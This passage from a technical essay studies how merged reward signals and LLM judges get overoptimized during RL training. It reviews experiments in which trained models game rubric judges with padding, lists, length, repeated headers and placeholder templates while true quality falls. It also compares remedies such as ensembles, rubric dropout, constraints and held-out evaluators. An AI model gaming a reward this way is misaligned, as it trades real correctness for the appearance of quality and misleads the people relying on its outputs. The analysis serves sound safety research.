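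Word counts can provide an extra check on verbosity, and questions with known answers can do the same for correctness. The human ratings are still needed because they cover all three traits.

The model that the developer is about to train should write the answers, at the same sampling settings as in training. With four answers to each of 200 prompts, the two people would give 4,800 ratings. Within each column of scores, the developer then subtracts the prompt's average from each score, and computes the 36 correlations among the nine columns. Nine are between scores for the same attribute from different methods, nine are between different attributes within a method, and 18 are between different attributes from different methods. If the answers are otherwise independent, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval of about 0.44 to 0.56, which is narrow enough to apply Campbell and Fiske's criteria.

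Each method also needs a reliability estimate for answers to the same prompt. The second human rating and the judge's repeated scores provide two of these. A reward-model head gives the same score every time, which makes it look perfectly reliable. It still looks almost perfectly reliable when the prompts are reworded, a method that gave Modrzejewski and Radzikowski reliabilities of 0.95 to 0.99. But when they retrained small reward models with identical settings, the new versions ranked 15% to 19% of answer pairs differently. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.83 to 0.89 between versions. Retraining takes a lot of compute, but it shows how much of a score depends on chance variation between training runs.

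| Pattern within prompts | Likely explanation | What to do before training |
|---|---|---|
| Each head agrees best with human ratings of its own attribute | The heads separate the attributes | Keep them as separate rewards |
| Two heads correlate strongly, but different people's ratings of the two attributes don't | Halo in the reward model | Replace one head with a different method |
| Different people's ratings of the two attributes also correlate strongly | The attributes overlap in these answers | Merge them, or add prompts on which they conflict |
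| The head and the judge agree with each other but not with people | A bias shared by language models | Keep the judge out of the validation, and revise both scores |
| Correlations are low and so are reliabilities | Noise | Improve the rubric or average more scores |

The third row is the easiest to misread because people also have halo effects. Comparing one person's correctness ratings with another's coherence ratings removes the effect of impressions that only one of them has, but not the effect of a shared preference for polished writing. The polish-only edits described earlier would show whether the correctness scores depend on polish.

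## What happens when a merged signal is optimized, and what reduces the damage

A judge that gives polished answers extra credit will misrank some answers in an evaluation. In training, the same judge rewards polish thousands of times, and the model learns to produce polished answers. A developer can estimate before training how much of the reward will go to polish, because that depends on how the parts of the separate scores add up when they are merged.

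### How averaging concentrates a shared impression

Suppose that a judge marks each answer on five criteria and the reward is the average mark. As in the earlier worked example, 36% of the variance in each mark comes from the trait, 36% from the judge's overall impression of the answer and 28% from random error, and any two traits correlate at 0.3. The variance of the sum of the five marks then has three parts:

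- traits: $0.36 \times (5 + 20 \times 0.3) = 3.96$
- impression: $0.36 \times 5^2 = 9.00$
- error: $0.28 \times 5 = 1.40$

Averaging the five marks cancels most of the random error, and the traits reinforce one another only a little. The impression is the same in all five marks, so averaging doesn't reduce it. Its share of the variance rises from 36% in a single mark to about 63% (9.00/14.36) in the average. Adding more criteria from the same judge would push that share towards 77%.

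A second judge marking the same criteria helps only if it forms different impressions.

| Reward | Traits | Impression | Error | Gain in average quality | Gain in impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 27.6% | 62.7% | 9.7% | 0.93 | 1.40 |
| Two judges, independent impressions | 43.2% | 49.1% | 7.6% | 1.16 | 1.24 |
| Two judges, impressions correlated at 0.8 | 31.0% | 63.5% | 5.5% | 0.98 | 1.41 |

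The last two columns show, in standard deviations, what a developer gains by sampling 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward, assuming that all parts of the reward are normally distributed. Each part then contributes to the chosen answer's above-average reward in proportion to its variance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this for a reward made up of true quality and noise. With one judge, the developer gets a better answer, but its quality improves less than whatever else impresses the judge.

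Selecting on the average of five marks raises average quality more than selecting on a single mark, which would raise it by only 0.70, so averaging is not a mistake in itself. It also raises the impression by more than the 1.06 that a single mark would produce.

The calculation assumes that the impression is unrelated to the traits, affects every criterion equally and stays the same during training, and that weights are equal and errors independent. For the training method described earlier, the variances must be measured across answers to the same prompt.

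Under these assumptions, quality always rises, but more slowly than the reward suggests. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of noise can't explain the declines they observed, so something else must also happen. For example, polish may start to displace content, or the model may start producing a kind of answer that the judge scores incorrectly.

### A shared flaw, a hidden trade-off and double counting

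A shared flaw lets the model raise every reward at once. In the example, a one-point rise (one standard deviation) in the judge's impression raises the average mark by 0.6, while the same rise in a single trait raises it by 0.12. If both are equally easy to change, the model gains five times as much from improving the impression as from improving any one trait.

**A hidden trade-off** is a conflict between two qualities that doesn't show before training. Suppose completeness is $g + t$ and correctness is $g - t$, where $g$ is general competence and $t$ is a tendency to include more claims. If $g$ and $t$ are independent and $g$ has four times the variance, the two qualities correlate at $(4-1)/(4+1) = 0.6$. Once training has made the answers about equally competent, only $t$ still varies and the correlation is −1. A reward that weights the two qualities equally gives no incentive to change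 $t$, but one that favors completeness will increase $t$, which makes answers more complete and less correct.

**Double counting** gives one quality more influence than the developer intended. Suppose a reward adds helpfulness, correctness and conciseness with equal weights, and the first two are the same quality, which is nearly true in HelpSteer2. If conciseness is unrelated to them and all three scores have equal variance, the duplicated quality accounts for 4 of the 5 units of variance, or 80%. This does no damage if the developer wants that balance, but the equal weights don't show it.

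These problems need different remedies. Merging the duplicates fixes the last one and leaves a judge's taste for polish untouched.

### Why correlations measured before training may not last

A correlation describes the answers the model was writing when the developer measured the correlation, and training shifts those answers toward higher reward. In the one-judge example, quality and impression are unrelated at the start. Among answers with equal rewards, however, they correlate at −0.80, because an answer that impresses the judge less needs more quality to get the same reward. As most answers approach the top of the scale, their rewards become nearly equal, so quality and impression move closer to this negative correlation.

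Rare answers that are bad but highly rewarded are another danger. Suppose that reward and true quality correlate at 0.95, except that one answer in a million gets a reward five standard deviations above average when its quality is 100 standard deviations below. These answers lower the overall correlation only to about 0.945, and a sample of 10,000 answers will almost certainly contain none, but training can make them common. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) states more generally that, in situations the original model never reaches, the true reward can be arbitrarily low without changing the measured correlation.

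Correlations between reward models can fall during optimization. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size, with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test data. They used one of these to train a model to summarise Reddit posts, and every 2,000 steps they had pairs of reward models rank five new summaries of each post. The average rank correlation fell during training, and it fell most when the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak. Agreement was much lower between reward models from different pretraining runs than between those from the same run.

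Reward models can also agree on a preference that the labels do not support. In the same study's data on helpful dialogue, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training, lists made up roughly half of the answers under three of the five reward models, and under the average of all five. A developer who checked the correlation between lists and preference in the original data would have found no sign of this problem.

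In a controlled experiment, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an LLM judge a known bias and look for when reward and quality diverge. They distinguish how easily a model discovers a bias from how much it can exploit it. This distinction matters for a matrix computed before training, because the matrix can reveal a bias only if the answers already vary in the feature that triggers it.

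### From one reward model to several

The standard experiment on *overoptimization*, in which pushing a reward too far makes true quality worse, replaces people with a large reward model. Gao and colleagues had a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels, and then optimized a language model against each proxy. They measured the distance $d$ from the original model as the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much the distribution of answers has changed. Two formulas described the gold score well:

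$$R_{\text{best of }n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ describes how quickly they wear off. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ when the developer selects the best of $n$ answers, and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ in reinforcement learning. The proxy score keeps rising past both points.

Larger proxies and more labels allowed higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even large proxies were barely better than chance. A larger language model started out better and gained less from the reward, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

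An obvious next step is to average several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this in the same kind of synthetic set-up with encouraging results, but Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preference data, were less optimistic. They used their largest reward models to select summaries, then had another reward model, trained on the same preference data, compare each selected summary with one from the original model. The selected summary was rated higher 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members had different pretraining.

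Ensembles did not stop errors that all their members shared. Besides the lists, summaries roughly doubled in length. Optimizing a different reward, for factual consistency, made summaries shorter, with fewer numbers, and again every member of the ensemble scored them highly. These results illustrate the last row of the variance table, because averaging removes the biases specific to each reward model but leaves the ones they share.

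In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied a sum of two rewards. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured overlap with the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They defined true quality as an average of other automatic measures of wording and diversity. Training on either reward alone first raised this quality score and then lowered it.

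The researchers then fitted a surface to quality as a function of both rewards. Its highest point was not at the two separate peaks, and they conclude that correlation between the rewards shifts the point at which each becomes harmful. Targeting the joint peak did produce better results than targeting the separate peaks. But they never varied the correlation, and the joint and separate peaks can differ for other reasons, such as a direct interaction between wording and intent. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for tuning the rewards together than for correlation as the explanation.

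### Rubrics as rewards

Recent work has moved from reward models to rubrics written for each prompt. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared both judges with a panel of three models that took no part in training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

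With the weak judge, the reward climbed while the panel's score levelled off. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured how often all three panel members rejected a criterion that the judge had newly started to credit. This rejection rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

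The rise may overstate how much worse the exploitation became. Once a model stops improving, few of its new credits reflect real gains, and random variation in the judge's verdicts accounts for a larger share of them. HealthBench, a separate medical test, provides more convincing evidence. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint, when it scored 0.316.

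The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. Of the errors, 36% came from accepting an answer that met only part of a compound criterion, 35% from crediting something the answer only implied, and 29% from accepting a loose match. GPT-5.4 wrote the descriptions used to classify both judges' errors, which may have made the errors look more alike. Still, the similarity suggests that a stronger judge of the same kind makes the same kinds of errors less often.

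Reducing the judge's errors exposed a trade-off in the rubrics. On the medical questions, the panel preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on separate qualities:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
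| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

This may be because criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, had 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics. Criteria that require the judge to verify a claim or check that something is absent had 8.6%. Training raised the share of satisfied criteria from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and lowered it from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. Answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

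Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and they ran each configuration only once. The rubric-free judges are also language models, so a bad impression of a bloated answer could have lowered several of their marks at once. But a bad impression can't explain why completeness rose while the rest fell, which fits a trade-off much better than a general halo effect.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found an even clearer decline with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the outside judge. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions and tested it on the harder part of HealthBench every 20 steps. Both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when the outside judge's score reached 31.2%. The outside judge's score then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the outside judge's score fell by about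 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

They attribute the decline to criteria such as "well-organized" that recur across many prompts, so that one template earns credit on all of them. By the end, the model's answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists. Every late answer to the science questions also hit the length limit, so some of the 22-point fall may have come from unfinished answers.

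### Merging, reweighting and dropping criteria

If two rewards cannot be distinguished in a multitrait-multimethod matrix, merging them restores the intended balance between the duplicated quality and the others. In the example with helpfulness, correctness and conciseness, replacing the first two with their average cuts the duplicated quality's share of the variance from 80% to 50%. The merged score still contains the judge's impression. There seem to be no direct tests comparing a model trained on the original criteria with one trained on merged criteria.

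The nearest evidence comes from rubric dropout, in which the developer randomly leaves out a share of the criteria at each training step and uses the same remaining criteria for every answer to a prompt. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter model, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medical: best | Medical: late | Science: best | Science: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
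| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the damage but did not prevent it. On science questions, both dropout runs still fell 16 to 18 points from their peak scores. Training without dropout and stopping at the best checkpoint would have given a score of 67.5, ten points higher than the late score with dropout. Picking the best of about 30 noisy checkpoints inflates that score, but surely not by ten points.

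By the study's own mathematics, if the developer drops each criterion with probability $f$, the expected reward signal is multiplied by $1-f$ and otherwise stays the same. Dropout therefore still rewards a flaw on average. It makes the signal noisier for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion, but an impression that affects every criterion also affects every subset. Keeping three of the five marks in the earlier example lowers the impression's share from 63% to 56%, and most of the difference goes to random error.

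Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout further. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a block removes the requirement 50% of the time. Yang and colleagues grouped criteria by similar wording and found that block dropout did better than ordinary dropout in both subjects at all three model sizes. Block dropout also removed more of the reward's variance (about 30% versus 20%), but they report that it still did better when the variance removed was matched. Each condition was run only once, so the consistency across settings is more persuasive than any single difference.

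POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria that vary most among answers, did worse than the unmodified reward, with a late medical score of 27.0 against 28.2. This makes sense if the criteria that still vary late in training are the ones the model is learning to game.

Normalizing rewards separately solves a different problem, which arises when a developer adds rewards before comparing answers. A pair of answers with totals of 0 and 1 then produces the same standardized difference as a pair with totals of 0 and 2. *GDPO* (2026) standardizes each reward within the group first, so an answer that scores higher on two rewards gets more credit than one that scores higher on only one. On a tool-use task, this improved both format and correctness. But the five marks in the variance example already have equal variances, so separate normalization would leave the impression's share at 63%. When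 a reward varies within a group only because of noise, separate normalization can also magnify that noise until it counts as much as a real difference in correctness.

*CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) proposes writing new criteria for every prompt. It proves that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some true reward that no weighted sum of them can predict. The proof also applies to CARMO's own method if the number of criteria it generates is limited, because the score on "the first criterion generated for this prompt" is also a function of the prompt and the answer. The experiments measure benchmark accuracy and win rates, not whether the criteria remain valid under reinforcement learning. In the 2026 rubric studies, models exploited rubrics that were already specific to each prompt.

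### Removing length and noise

Length is the easiest bias to measure, so developers often try to remove it first. Zhang and colleagues tested ODIN, which trains separate scores for quality and length, on prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data. The policy and the reward models they tested all had 2 billion parameters, and the gold score came from a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. The gold score rose modestly when they used ODIN to pick the best of up to 405 answers, but correcting for length alone did not stop it from falling during reinforcement learning.

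Combining an overall preference score with scores for separate attributes raised the gold score steadily in both tests. When the two kinds of score came from separately trained models, however, the combination did worse than the preference score alone at selecting answers, because the attribute model was weak. Training both on one shared representation worked best. These results depend on a single gold model, which may itself score long answers higher and therefore score any method that removed length lower.

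Complete answers often need more words than incomplete ones, so subtracting everything that length predicts from a score also removes some of the credit for completeness. Lengthening answers without adding content, then measuring how much their scores change, gives a better estimate of how much to subtract.

Another proposal, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), measures how much a judge's scores move under harmless changes such as reformatting. It then shrinks the scores towards a center and adds random noise, which limits how often such a change can shift the results by more than a chosen amount. The adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. The guarantee covers one fixed batch of answers, while training produces new ones at every step. The method would probably help little as a training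 reward anyway, because standardizing rewards within a group cancels uniform shrinkage, and noise with an average of zero leaves the expected reward for the bias unchanged.

### Constraints in place of sums

When rewards are summed, a model can offset a loss on one quality with a gain on another, as the rubric-trained model did when it gave up conciseness for completeness. A constraint instead sets a level that each reward must reach or not exceed. Moskovitz and colleagues found the levels at which their two rewards stopped tracking quality, then trained the model to stay as close as possible to its original behavior while the rewards reached those levels. The weights on the rewards adjusted automatically during training, rising when a reward was below its target.

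Two versions, one requiring the rewards to reach their targets and one requiring them to match the targets exactly, beat a fixed sum whose weights the researchers had tuned with the same number of runs. A third version, which maximized the sum but capped each reward, did worse than both, apparently because training was unstable. Targets 10% too high or too low also gave worse results. When the researchers trained for three times as long, the exact-match version held up better than the fixed sum.

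The results are averaged over five random seeds, or three for the longer runs, which is better than in most of the 2026 studies. But the experiments used GPT-2 and only two rewards, and finding the targets required measuring true quality repeatedly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a single reward model, repeating the search several times and keeping the most conservative target.

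Constraints also depend on separate measurements. If one judge supplies all five marks, a more impressive style can lift every mark above its minimum without improving the qualities being marked. A minimum for conciseness is more useful when conciseness is measured by word count than by a judge that gives longer answers higher marks.

### Verifiable checks

A program that compares an answer with a known result forms no overall impression of the answer, but this gives less protection when a model can easily pass by luck. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' final answers with the reasoning behind them. Models almost never reached a correct answer to a mathematics problem through invalid reasoning. When they had to say which of two responses people preferred, their critiques were flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct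 verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

With only two options, this is roughly what guessing would produce. If a model has sound reasons for 60% of its verdicts and guesses the rest, it is right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts are guesses. A reward for the verdict alone reinforces those guesses as strongly as the sound judgments. Adding a reward for critiques that resembled human ones improved two 7- to 8-billion-parameter models on new comparisons. The percentages are somewhat uncertain because the researchers counted a critique as sound if it resembled the human one, and a different critique can also be valid.

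A narrow check can also reward omission. The summaries with fewer numbers in *Helping or Herding?* are an example, although their reward came from a learned model rather than a narrow check. A developer who rewards the absence of false claims also needs to measure whether the answer still contains the true ones.

### Measures kept out of training

In all the rubric experiments, the decline appeared in outside measures but not in the training reward. A separate evaluator model can still miss some of the overoptimization if it shares training data with the reward model. In *Helping or Herding?*, an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models detected less overoptimization than PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those preferences.

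The University of New Hampshire page on LLM judges argues that developers can build any automatic safeguard into a system, including a panel of judges or judges from different model families, and that the safeguard then stops working. In its example, evaluators define the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, a classic keyword ranking method, so BM25 gets a perfect score. The page recommends new human judgments of the current systems in every evaluation cycle. An outside judge can still be useful between cycles, as the rubric studies show, but each time a developer uses the judge's score to pick a checkpoint or a setting, that score becomes a little more like a training reward.

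Mahmoud and colleagues tested a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the model would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judge's reward didn't show when to stop. Measuring the gap could save money on evaluation, but it can't detect a bad rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, yet the panel still preferred the untrained model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

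### When a common cause is real

The variance calculation treated the shared 36% of the marks as an impression, but it could instead be general quality that the judge correctly recognized. In that case, about 90% of the variance in the five-criterion average would come from quality and 10% from error, and breaking up the shared part would discard the most useful signal in the reward. One judge's correlations would be identical in either case.

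There is evidence that optimizing one signal can improve many qualities. The University of New Hampshire page reports that reranking search results with an LLM judge also improves them according to human assessors. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, true quality and the reward rose together before they diverged. In the experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues described earlier, rewarding beneficial traits in one domain also improved behavior in others.

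A general reward may therefore make sense early in training, when most ways of raising it also improve the answers, but it can become harmful once the model has used up the easy improvements. Developers can check for this change by having people rate answers from successive checkpoints on each quality separately, without seeing the reward or knowing which checkpoint produced each answer. If correctness, relevance and conciseness all improve, the common part of the reward is helping to improve the answers. If only completeness improves, more training on the same reward will probably make the answers longer and less accurate.
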